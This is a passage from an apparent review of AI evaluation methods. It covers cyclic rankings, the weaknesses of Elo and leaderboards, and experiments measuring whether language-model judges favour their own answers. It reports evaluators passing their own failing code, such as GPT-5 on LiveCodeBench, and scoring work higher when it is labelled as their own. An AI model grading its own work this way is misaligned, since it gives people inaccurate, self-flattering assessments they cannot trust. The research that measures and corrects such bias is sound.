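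Elo gives the three agents the same rating and predicts 50% for every pairing, although in each pairing one agent wins two tasks out of three. A leaderboard with a fixed baseline does worse, since it shows a clear winner that depends entirely on the baseline. A comes first when the baseline is B, B when it is C, and C when it is A. All three agents have a mean score of 66.7, but the mean is sensitive to margins, so raising B's writing score from 80 to 95 would put B first without changing any wins.

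Such cycles occur among real agents. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined results between two versions of AlphaGo and a third Go program, Zen. One version of AlphaGo beat the second 70% of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

### Copies of tasks and agents

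Adding near-copies of a task gives it more weight. In the five-task example, adding four more tasks like task 5 puts B ahead in wins, five to four. Near-copies can also reverse the ranking by mean. If each of the first four tasks appears five times and task 5 once, A moves ahead with a mean of 57.6 to B's 56.7.

This can happen unintentionally, for instance when a benchmark contains many similar coding problems because they are easy to write. But people can also exploit it. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can submit any prompt any number of times to Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, so a person could raise a model's score by repeating prompts that suit it.

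Copies of agents also distort ratings. If an exact copy of B is added to the three-agent cycle, A's average win rate rises from 50% to 56% because A now has two opponents that it usually beats, while C's falls to 44%. If a match between B and its copy counts as a tie, A ranks first, although the copy adds no new information about A.

Even without a cycle, adding copies of an agent to the pool can make a rating's predictions less accurate. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Fitted to these three results alone, Elo predicts that A will beat C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, the prediction drops to about 63%, because the many close matches against B outweigh the one-sided match between A and C. Elo still ranks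 the agents correctly, but its predicted win rate badly understates A's advantage over C.

### Methods that resist cycles and copies

**Nash averaging**, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, treats evaluation as a game. One player chooses a mix of agents, and the other chooses a mix of tasks that minimizes their score. At the equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its mix. Each agent's rating is its average score on the equilibrium mix of tasks. When agents play each other directly, both players choose agents. A copied task shares the original's weight, so adding copies doesn't change the ratings. In the five-task example, the equilibrium puts about 94% of the weight on the first four tasks and 6% on task 5, and A and B tie at 57.1.

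The method's drawback is that an adversary chooses the tasks. Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight game-playing agents on 54 Atari games. It gave no weight to 50 of the games, and four agents tied for first place. When they added a human and an agent that acts at random, the method again used four games, but only one was the same as before. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language-model agents, 86.5% of the weight went to web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first, so GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5-turbo. The scores also need a common scale, or a game with large negative scores would receive all the weight.

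**Voting rules** avoid the need for a common scale. Lanctot and colleagues treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents, then combine the rankings as in an election. No rule has every desirable property, so the organisers have to choose which ones they want. A Condorcet-consistent rule always elects the agent that beats every other agent in a majority vote between the two, if there is one. Under a population-consistent rule, an agent that wins on two separate sets of tasks also wins on the combined set. No rule that always returns a definite winner can guarantee both properties.

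*Maximal lotteries* get around this by returning probabilities. The method finds a mix of agents that no other mix outvotes on average. A Condorcet winner gets 100%, and in the three-agent cycle each agent gets a third. The method has both kinds of consistency and resists copied agents, but not copied tasks, which count as extra votes. Lanctot and colleagues defend this because it lets an evaluator give important tasks more weight. All voting rules discard the margin on each task, so they choose A in the five-task example, just as the win rate does.

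**Soft Condorcet Optimization** produces ratings instead of an election result. The ideal ranking would be the one that contradicts the fewest pairwise results in the votes, but finding it is impractical with many agents. Lanctot and colleagues therefore replace the count of contradictions with a smooth approximation that a computer can reduce step by step. If agent a beat agent b, the penalty is

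1 / (1 + e^((θ_a − θ_b)/τ))

where θ is an agent's rating and τ sets how gradual the curve is. The penalty is close to 0 if a's rating is far above b's, and close to 1 if it is far below. Bradley–Terry's penalty for the same mistake grows without limit, which is why A's five wins over B could outweigh its losses to C in the five-vote example. The new method puts C first, and a theorem guarantees that the best possible solution always gives a Condorcet winner the top rating.

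The computer may not find that solution, because the penalty function can have several low points. On real voting data, the method put the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of cases with up to 500 candidates, depending on the number of candidates, and in 56% of cases with more than 500. Unlike Elo ratings, these ratings do not predict win rates, and the theorem does not protect against copies.

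**Deviation ratings**, from Marris and colleagues, extend the game approach to three players. Two players each pick a model and compete for the higher score. The third picks the task and earns more when the two models' scores are far apart. The method finds the most stable equilibrium, the one where players lose the most by deviating. It then rates each model by what a player would gain or lose by always choosing it. The ratings always exist and are unique, and adding copies of models or tasks does not change them. A model that is at least as good as another on every task never gets a lower rating.

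These methods often don't produce a single winner. On the benchmark LiveBench, four models, one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, tied for first place because each was strong on different tasks. Marris and colleagues consider this the right answer when no model is best at everything. That is reasonable, but it gives little help to someone who must choose one model. The method also relies on differences between scores, so rescaling one task's scores can change the result.

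| Method | Resists copied agents | Resists copied tasks | Always puts a Condorcet winner first | Uses margins | Winner of the five-task example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Yes | No | No | Yes | B |
| Elo or Bradley–Terry | No | No | No | No | A |
| Nash averaging over tasks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Tie |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | No | Yes | No | A |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | No guarantee | No | Yes, at the best solution | No | A |
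| Deviation ratings | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Tie |

The table doesn't identify a best ranking method. Ranking A first because it wins most tasks ignores its 80-point loss, and a method that accounts for that loss may rank A lower.

### How often AI judges produce cycles

These examples prove that rankings can reverse, but they don't show how often this happens. Several experiments have measured one cause, cycles in AI judges' choices. For comparison, a judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, since two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles.

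Xu and colleagues found cycles on 4% to 8% of instructions when GPT-4-Turbo judged three models, with the highest rate when the three were similar in quality. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was 21% to 23%, not much lower than coin flips would produce. Much of the cycling came from the judges' sensitivity to the order of the answers. Yet when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models.

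Later results are similar. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four AI judges compare summaries from eight systems on 30 documents. For coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cycles. Across all four criteria tested, between a third and two thirds of the documents had at least one cycle. The share of documents can be much higher than the share of triples because eight systems form 56 triples, and one cycle is enough to count a document. Ranking methods designed to repair cycles agreed with human rankings no better than plain win rates did. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counted only triples in which the judge picked the same winners after the answers swapped places. At most 1.7% of those were cycles.

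Most cycles seem to come from comparisons between answers of similar quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which ties accounted for 85% to 90% of the inconsistencies, and notes that people also disagree about close pairs. A cycle among three almost equal answers does little harm unless a leaderboard ranks them first, second and third.

Organisers can check for cycles without an answer key. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends Kendall and Smith's *coefficient of consistency*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cycles to the largest possible number. A judge with no cycles therefore scores 1. The number of cycles is the number of triples minus the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all agents, where s is the number of rivals an agent beats. If one of four agents beats the other three, and those three form a cycle, the count is 4 − 3 = 1.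 The maximum for four agents is 2, so the coefficient is 0.5, even though the winner is clear.

A judge whose preferences contain no cycles can still be unreliable, because it may give a different ranking every time. Pokharel and colleagues asked three models to rank homeless households and emergency patients by priority. Llama had the fewest cycles within a run, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next. The researchers recommend measuring both cycles and consistency across runs.

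Elo's theoretical faults may matter less than the examples suggest. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for ranking agents from a limited number of results. Elo was consistently reliable in practice. Soft Condorcet Optimization did about as well on simulated data and significantly better on real Atari results. In the earlier Atari comparison, all nine voting rules put the same agent first, and only one of the eight agents changed its position relative to the others. However, these tests involved few deliberate copies, which developers have a reason to create when a leaderboard is public.

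### How public leaderboards turn votes into ranks

The best-known public leaderboard began as Chatbot Arena. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one before the site reveals the models' names (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. The voters are people, but the same calculation works for votes from AI judges.

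The site, now called Arena, has published its ranking code. According to LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code fits the Bradley–Terry model and an extension that can take account of the context of a vote, and it can produce a leaderboard that controls for style. Such controls typically add a term to the model:

log-odds that i beats j = β_i − β_j + γ × (difference in style)

The style difference might be the gap in length or in the amount of formatting, and γ is estimated from the votes along with the ratings. Suppose a model wins 60% of its matches against a rival but always writes longer answers, and data from other matches show that this much extra length adds 0.4 to the log-odds of winning. A 60% win rate is also about 0.4 in log-odds, so the two models' adjusted ratings are about equal. The adjustment estimates which model would win if both wrote in the same style. If the longer answers are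 better because they contain more useful detail, the adjustment also removes credit for some real quality.

Such adjustments can matter more than cycles. Xu and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Arena's human ranking. Controlling for length raised the rank correlation from 81.4% to 95.0%. Replacing the fixed baseline with a full tournament, in which every model met every other, raised it only from 81.4% to 85.4%. The two changes together gave 96.4%. (The human ranking was itself adjusted for style, which favours the length control.)

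Small differences in score can still produce different ranks. In LMArena's worked example, OpenAI's o3 scores 1079.4 and a version of GPT-4o scores 1078.1. At those scores, o3 would be expected to win 50.2% of their matches, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. LMArena therefore reports each model's rank with a *rank spread*, the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow.

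A rank spread does not correct for selective publication. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that some developers tested models privately on the site and published only selected scores. The interval for o3 implies a standard error of about 3.3 points. With that error, a developer who tested ten equally good versions and published only the best score would gain about 5 points on average from luck, four times the gap between o3 and GPT-4o. Arena's April 2026 policy restricts the leaderboard to models generally available to the public. That rule alone would not remove the advantage, since a developer could still test several versions and release the one that scored highest.

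## Experiments with an answer key: do evaluators favour their own work?

An evaluator that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or it may have written the best answer. Researchers need an answer key to tell which. Unit tests and known solutions are the most trustworthy keys, while human raters and AI models whose own answers aren't being compared are weaker substitutes. Researchers have tried all of these since 2024, and the better controls have changed both how much bias they find and which models look biased.

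### Self-recognition and the missing control

Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets. Each model then saw one of its own summaries next to one by a person or another model. In one test it had to pick the better summary, and in another the one it had written. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's preference 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and averaged the model's confidence.

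All three models favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 could pick out its own work with 73.5% accuracy. To test whether recognising its own work makes a model prefer it, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. 500 examples were enough to raise accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship.

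This is a correlation, and Panickssery and colleagues don't claim to have proved a cause. They did rule out one alternative explanation, that the training had improved the summaries, because evaluators slightly preferred the ones written before training. A small test with false author labels also suggested recognition as the cause, though only for two of the models and one of the datasets.

The larger problem is that the experiment did not control for quality. A model that writes better summaries than another should prefer its own. The researchers acknowledge this and offer indirect evidence of bias. Suppose model A prefers its own summary to B's in 70% of cases, and B prefers its own to A's in 50%. These figures add up to 120%, so in at least 20% of cases both models prefer their own summaries, and they cannot both be right. The real figures also added up to more than 100%, so at least one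 model in each pair misjudges some summaries, but the figures don't show which one.

### Subtracting a neutral verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, added the missing comparison. Three models that were not under test voted on which answer was better, and the *DBG score* is the difference between two win rates:

DBG = evaluator's win rate according to itself − its win rate according to the neutral models

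Under the Bradley–Terry model, whose curve is written σ here, an evaluator with bias b prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the true quality gap between the two answers. A neutral judge prefers that answer with probability σ(δ). The difference between these probabilities is the effect of b, but the curve flattens towards its ends, so the same bias gives a smaller score when the answers are far apart in quality. A bias of 0.5 adds 12 points when the answers are equal (δ = 0) but only 2 points when δ = 3. DBG scores against a weak opponent and a strong one are therefore not directly comparable.

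One result shows why the subtraction is needed. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama gave Qwen only 50.0%. The neutral models gave Qwen 54.5%, so if anything Qwen underrated itself, although comparing only Qwen's and Llama's judgements would suggest self-preference.

Small models had by far the worst scores. Against the same Llama opponent, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion version, so Chen and colleagues recommend larger models as judges. But an evaluator that picks winners at random gives itself a win rate of 50%. If the neutral models give it 8%, its DBG score is 42 points, even though it has no preference for its own work.

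The neutral models' verdicts are also imperfect. On 100 questions, they gave one model a win rate of 66%, close to the 63% that people gave it, but they agreed with people on the winner of only 74 questions (a kappa of about 0.43). Errors in the neutral verdicts could easily produce a DBG score of two or three points.

### Regression on human scores

The DBG score depends on pairwise choices. For evaluators that give scores, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fitted a regression that uses human scores as the measure of quality. Leaving out an adjustment for the kind of quality being rated, it is

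evaluator's score = a + β × human score + γ × (own answer) + λ × (same family) + error

The terms in brackets are 1 if true and 0 if not. The constant a represents the evaluator's general leniency, β measures how closely it follows the human scores, γ is the bonus it gives itself, and λ is the bonus it gives related models. With a = 0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, an evaluator gives 0.40 to an answer from another company's model that people scored at 0.5, and 0.65 to its own answer with the same human score.

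Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators rated each of the 5,364 answers. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mostly on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude models also favoured other models from their own families. The biases were small, but so were the differences between models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that the 0.02 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o is comparable to the self-bias they measured, so self-bias could decide which of the two ranks higher.

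The method depends on accurate human scores. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but most scores were high, and agreement beyond chance was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect). Such noise makes β too small, so if an evaluator writes better answers than its peers, γ includes some of that real difference in quality. Reassuringly, the results changed little when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from other AI families.

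The regression also counts differences in taste as self-bias, for example when an evaluator uses bullet points and rates answers that have them higher than the annotators do. Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested one such preference, for longer answers, and found that it made almost no difference.

### Pairs of equal quality

A more direct approach is to compare only answers that are equally good, as Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, did. Twenty models answered 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took no other part, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders. The bias is the difference between two shares:

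self-preference = PIR − Null-PIR

The first term, the "probabilistic inclination ratio", is the share of pairs in which the evaluator chose its own answer both times. The second term is a baseline from pairs in which both answers came from other models. The researchers label one answer the target and count how often the evaluator chooses it both times.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a self-preference score of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a score of −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three had scores close to zero.

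A model can score zero without being fair. Llama-3.2-3B scored almost exactly zero because both of its shares were 0.7%, which means its choice nearly always depended on the order of the answers. Yang and colleagues therefore also require an evaluator to identify the better of two answers 80% of the time when the answers are at least 2.5 points apart.

The pairs may not have been equal in quality. The two graders differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point tolerance. Averaging their scores helps, and on deliberately difficult cases the division into equal and unequal pairs matched human judgements 79.8% of the time. But if the graders slightly underrate a model's answers, the method will count the model's choice of those answers as bias. Claude's negative score could likewise mean that the graders overrated its answers.

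Subtracting the baseline probably does not remove general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The baseline includes each pair in both directions, so each answer is the target once. It therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the evaluator gave a consistent verdict, whatever style the evaluator favours. Subtracting it corrects for inconsistency, but an evaluator that favours short answers and writes them will still appear to prefer its own work.

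### Unearned credit and equally wrong answers

Roytburg and colleagues start by separating two kinds of mistake that a single bias score combines. Let A be the share of questions on which the evaluator's answer really is better. Let M be the average probability that it votes for its own answer on those questions, and U the same probability on the questions where its answer is worse. Then

bias = (1 − A) × U − A × (1 − M)

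The first product is *unearned credit*, and the second is *unrecognised merit*. Suppose an evaluator's answer is better on 60 of 100 questions. It wrongly votes for itself on 10 of the other 40, and wrongly votes against itself on 10 of the 60. The two errors cancel, so the bias is 0.4 × 0.25 − 0.6 × 0.167 = 0, although the evaluator gave itself ten wins it did not deserve. The DBG score has the same weakness, because it measures the same difference.

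Looking only at unearned credit avoids this problem, but an evaluator that cannot tell good answers from bad will also vote for its own bad ones. The control described in the first section corrects for this by swapping in another model's inferior answer to the same question:

excess = P(vote for own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer)

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experiments with this control, including one by Panickssery and colleagues and one by Chen and colleagues. The control reverses the conclusion about size for the Qwen2.5 models, again paired with Llama-3.1-70B.

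| Evaluator's size (billions of parameters) | Vote for own inferior answer | Vote for another model's inferior answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| 14 | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest model was guessing, regardless of who wrote the answer. The larger models were much better at rejecting inferior answers, but less so when the answers were their own. So the smallest model, with its DBG score of 41.7, shows no self-preference, while the 14-billion-parameter model, which looked almost fair, does. Both measurements are useful, because a developer who lets the smallest model grade itself will still get an inflated result, but hiding the author's identity will not fix it.

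Results varied widely on other tasks. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 54.1%, of which 20.0 points were excess, though this result rests on only 20 problems. Llama-3.2-3B had a probability of 30.6% and an excess of −5.1 points, so it was slightly more likely to vote for other models' wrong answers than for its own. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 65.4%, and its excess of 23.3 points was one of the largest.

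The news summaries from the 2024 experiment gave the most surprising result. GPT-4 preferred its own inferior XSUM summaries with a probability of 47.2%, compared with about 70% for other models' inferior summaries, an excess of −22.8 percentage points. The control may overcorrect here because it matches summaries by outcome, not by quality. The replacement summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and they may have been better than GPT-4's even though they lost to the same rival.

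The excess was positive and statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset, so about half of the earlier findings hold up. Roytburg and colleagues also report that the control reduced measured self-preference by 89.6% on average. Their abstract describes this number as the share of self-preference that the significant results cover, but the table of results shows that it is the average percentage reduction across the 50 combinations other than news summaries. That average includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur when the excess is negative, so it is not the share of the bias that was spurious. The underlying averages are easier to interpret. Evaluators voted for their own inferior answers with a probability of about 39%, and for other models' inferior answers with a probability of about 34%.

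The remaining five points need not mean that the evaluator favours answers because they are its own. An evaluator that misreads a question may write a wrong answer and then judge it correct because of the same misreading. Roytburg and colleagues partly tested this explanation by using only replacement answers that made the same error as the evaluator's. Qwen2.5-32B still favoured its own answers by about 12 points, averaged over maths, coding and MMLU, so a shared wrong answer cannot be the whole explanation for that model.

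### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues asked whether self-preference would disappear if the criteria left no room for interpretation. They used IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems on which every unit test became a yes-or-no criterion. Twelve models acted as both authors and evaluators. The *overestimation rate* of evaluator J for author G is

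O(J, G) = criteria that G failed and J passed / criteria that G failed

The self-preference ratio from the first section is then O(J, J) divided by the average of O(J, G) over authors from other model families.

On IFEval the ratio was above 1 for 11 of the 12 evaluators, but the researchers count it as statistically significant for only two. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47, for example, is based on 32 failures, of which it wrongly passed seven. On LiveCodeBench most evaluators were clearly biased. GPT-5's ratio was 20.15, even though it was the most accurate evaluator, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

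The two results are compatible because this kind of error barely affects overall accuracy. GPT-5's own code failed only 337 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of those failures, or 38.0%. Those 128 errors are about 0.2% of the nearly 70,000 verdicts in the experiment. When the code came from unrelated models, GPT-5 wrongly passed 1.9% of failures.

A ratio of 20 also depends heavily on the low rate in its denominator. Using plain differences instead of ratios changes which evaluators look most biased.

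| Benchmark and evaluator | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench: GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 36.1 |
| LiveCodeBench: GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 16.6 |
| LiveCodeBench: Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 19.9 |
| HealthBench: GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| HealthBench: Gemma 3 4B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.2 | 7.7 |

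On LiveCodeBench, GPT-oss-120B looks far more biased than Llama 4 Maverick by the ratio, but slightly less biased by the difference. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, GPT-5 looks more biased than Gemma by the ratio, but less biased by the difference. The ratio measures how strongly authorship changes an evaluator's error rate, while the difference measures how many extra failures get through per hundred, which is closer to what someone using the grades would want to know. If GPT-5's error rate for other models' work fell from 1.9% to 0.95%, its ratio would double to 40, but the difference would rise by only about one point. Readers can calculate both measures if a paper reports the evaluator's error rates for its own and other models' work, as Pombal and colleagues do in an appendix.

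The effect on the final score also depends on how often a model's own code fails, so neither number measures it alone. GPT-5's code failed so few of the 5,685 tests that its 128 wrong passes could raise its own pass rate by at most 2.3 points. Maverick's 1,629 wrong passes could raise its own by up to 29 points, although most of that comes from leniency it also shows to other models.

GPT-5's ratio may also be high because its mistakes are harder to spot than those of models that are weaker at programming. Pombal and colleagues checked this by counting only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 when the other model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 with GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 with Qwen 3 235B. Difficulty therefore seems to account for part of the original ratio of 20, but a large bias remains.

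The results also support the link between self-preference and self-recognition that Panickssery and colleagues found. Nine evaluators had to say whether each piece of code was their own. When they recognised their own failing code, they were 1.88 times as likely to pass it as failing code from unrelated models. The ratio was 0.72 when they didn't recognise it.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposes another explanation, that evaluators prefer familiar text, meaning text they would have been likely to write themselves. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing answers that were about equally predictable to the evaluator. Among the most predictable quarter of answers, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, so familiarity does not fully explain the self-preference there. On IFEval the ratio was 0.94, so there was no self-preference left to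 explain.

### Where there is no right answer

HealthBench grades medical chatbots partly on matters such as tone, which no program can check, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models from different families as the reference. For each evaluator, they measured how far its scores differed from the reference, then subtracted its average leniency. Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100, GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6, and Maverick lowered its own by 0.2. Shifts of several points can easily change the order of leading models.

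Here, however, the method measures disagreement with a panel. Suppose GPT-5 writes thorough replies because it was trained to favour thoroughness. It will then give those replies high marks, and if the panel prefers brevity, the data can't show which preference is right. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on most others, although the estimates are imprecise. This could be because evaluators are more biased on those criteria or because the criteria depend more on taste.

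The ratio also depends on which models are in the reference panel. GPT-oss-120B was a member of the panel, and its ratio was exactly 1.00. Leaving its family out of the panel raised the ratio to 1.26. The experiments with unit tests and known answers are good evidence that some evaluators favour their own mistakes on checkable tasks, but they don't show how large the bias is for essays or advice.

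### How well the remedies work

Changing the evaluation format reduces self-preference somewhat. As the first section noted, the bias was most severe in pairwise choices, possibly because evaluators can more easily recognise their own answer when they see two side by side. Pombal and colleagues found much less of it on IFEval with either rubrics or single scores, though they did not run GPT-5 or the Claude models in the pairwise format. Yang and colleagues had strongly biased evaluators choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

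Making the answers more alike also lowers the scores. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, and the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Some of that drop may not reflect a change in preference. If the rewriting improved the weaker model's answers, that model's win rate among neutral judges would rise, and the DBG score would fall even for an evaluator that was guessing. Training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations reduced Llama's score from 10.5 to 2.1 points and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1.

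If human scores are available, Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated bonuses γ and λ from an evaluator's future scores. This takes little effort, but it assumes that the new answers resemble those used for the estimate. The bias varied between tasks and between the qualities being rated, so a correction estimated on one kind of work may not suit another.

Asking evaluators to reason before they answer does not reliably reduce self-preference. With the control for equally wrong answers, step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's excess on MMLU from 10.3 points to −4.8, but raised it on MATH-500 from 9.4 to 18.9. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning made evaluators slightly more accurate on IFEval without reducing their self-preference.

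Panels had the largest effect on GPT-5. On LiveCodeBench, Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5's verdicts with the majority vote of five models from different families, including GPT-5, and the ratio for its code fell from 20.15 to 4.18. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also on the panel, fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, no individual reduction was statistically significant.

Pombal and colleagues conclude that panels reduce self-preference without eliminating it, and note that panel members tend to make the same mistakes. But GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so the panel could pass a failure only if at least two other models were wrong. The remaining ratio of 4.18 may therefore be due more to GPT-5's mistakes being hard to detect than to favouritism. A panel of other companies' models would also miss many of these mistakes, and only running the tests would catch them.

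## Experiments that change what the evaluator knows about the author

Most of the experiments in the previous section showed evaluators unlabelled answers and measured whether they favoured their own. An evaluator could identify its own work by its style, so the results mix the effect of knowing the author with the effect of liking the text. Researchers have since tried to separate these effects by removing the style, attaching true and false labels, and varying how closely the author and the evaluator are related.

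### Judging choices instead of text

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style by having models choose ideas instead of writing them. Ten models each picked the 20 ideas they judged most useful for a single story from a pool of 200 one-sentence story ideas, and repeated the task 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the ideas depend on one another, and whether the story is worth telling.

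This task has no right answer, and every model picks from the same sentences, so an evaluator cannot recognise its own phrasing. A simple statistical classifier still identified the right model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Without labels, seven of the ten evaluators gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, while Qwen3.6-35B marked its own selections down by 0.90. But nearly every evaluator rated Kimi's selections among the best, so Kimi's high opinion of them may be fair. To adjust for this, the researchers fitted a regression:

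score = a + β × (own selection) + evaluator's leniency + author's quality + selection's quality + error

Here β is the bonus that evaluators give themselves. It was 0.18 points with all ten evaluators, but only 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. The researchers excluded these two because they barely distinguished between selections. For every criterion, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two adjacent scores.

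These two produced the effect even though they scored their own selections almost the same as everyone else's. This is probably because an evaluator that gives everything the same score appears to favor itself if its own selections are poor. Suppose Llama gives every selection 5.5, and the other evaluators rate Llama's selections a point below average. In the regression, Llama then appears to overrate its own selections by about a point, although its scores only fail to distinguish good selections from bad ones. Roytburg and colleagues found the same confusion between weakness and bias in pairwise choices.

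However, the self-preference disappears only on average. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten evaluators and let the bonus differ between them, its standard deviation across evaluators was 0.41 points, so some models may favour their own selections while others mark theirs down. The average bonus in that version was still 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.44, which is consistent with either no bias or a sizeable one.

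### Attaching a label

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired one of an evaluator's own selections with one from another model that the evaluator had scored about equally when neither was labeled. The evaluator then scored each selection separately, once labeled as its own and once labeled as another language model's, so half of the labels were false. None of the labels named a model, so a model's reputation could not affect the result.

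The same selection scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label (about 4.9 on average) than with the "other" label (about 4.5), whoever had really made it. The true source made a difference of only 0.02 points because the researchers had matched the pairs on the evaluator's own earlier scores. The label mattered most for how much the ideas depend on one another (0.57 points) and for originality (0.53), and least for coherence (0.29).

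Comparing these scores with the unlabelled ones shows whether evaluators raised their own scores or lowered those of others.

| Evaluator | Change with "own" label | Change with "other" label |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

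Six of the ten evaluators did both, including Gemini and Qwen in the table. Averaged over all ten, the "own" label raised scores by 0.15 points and the "other" label lowered them by 0.28, so about two thirds of the effect came from marking down work attributed to another model. Hiding which answer is the evaluator's own, while still labelling the rest as other models' work, would leave that larger part in place.

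The effect was smaller on more ordinary work. In a follow-up, the ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and another model rewrote them all in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10. It raised novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12, so it did not make evaluators more generous on every criterion. The direction of the effect may also depend on the field, since a medical panel that compared blinded and named grading, described in the next section, found an effect in the opposite direction.

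### Authors trained on the evaluator's data

Developers often train a new *student* model on answers written by a stronger one. The student picks up some of the stronger model's habits, and an evaluator that shares those habits may overrate the student. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage* and distinguished three ways the model that wrote the training data can be related to the evaluator. The two models can be the *same model*. They can have an *inheritance relationship*, in which one was made by training the other further or by training on its outputs. Or they can belong to the *same family*, like two versions of GPT, which share a basic design and much of their original training data.

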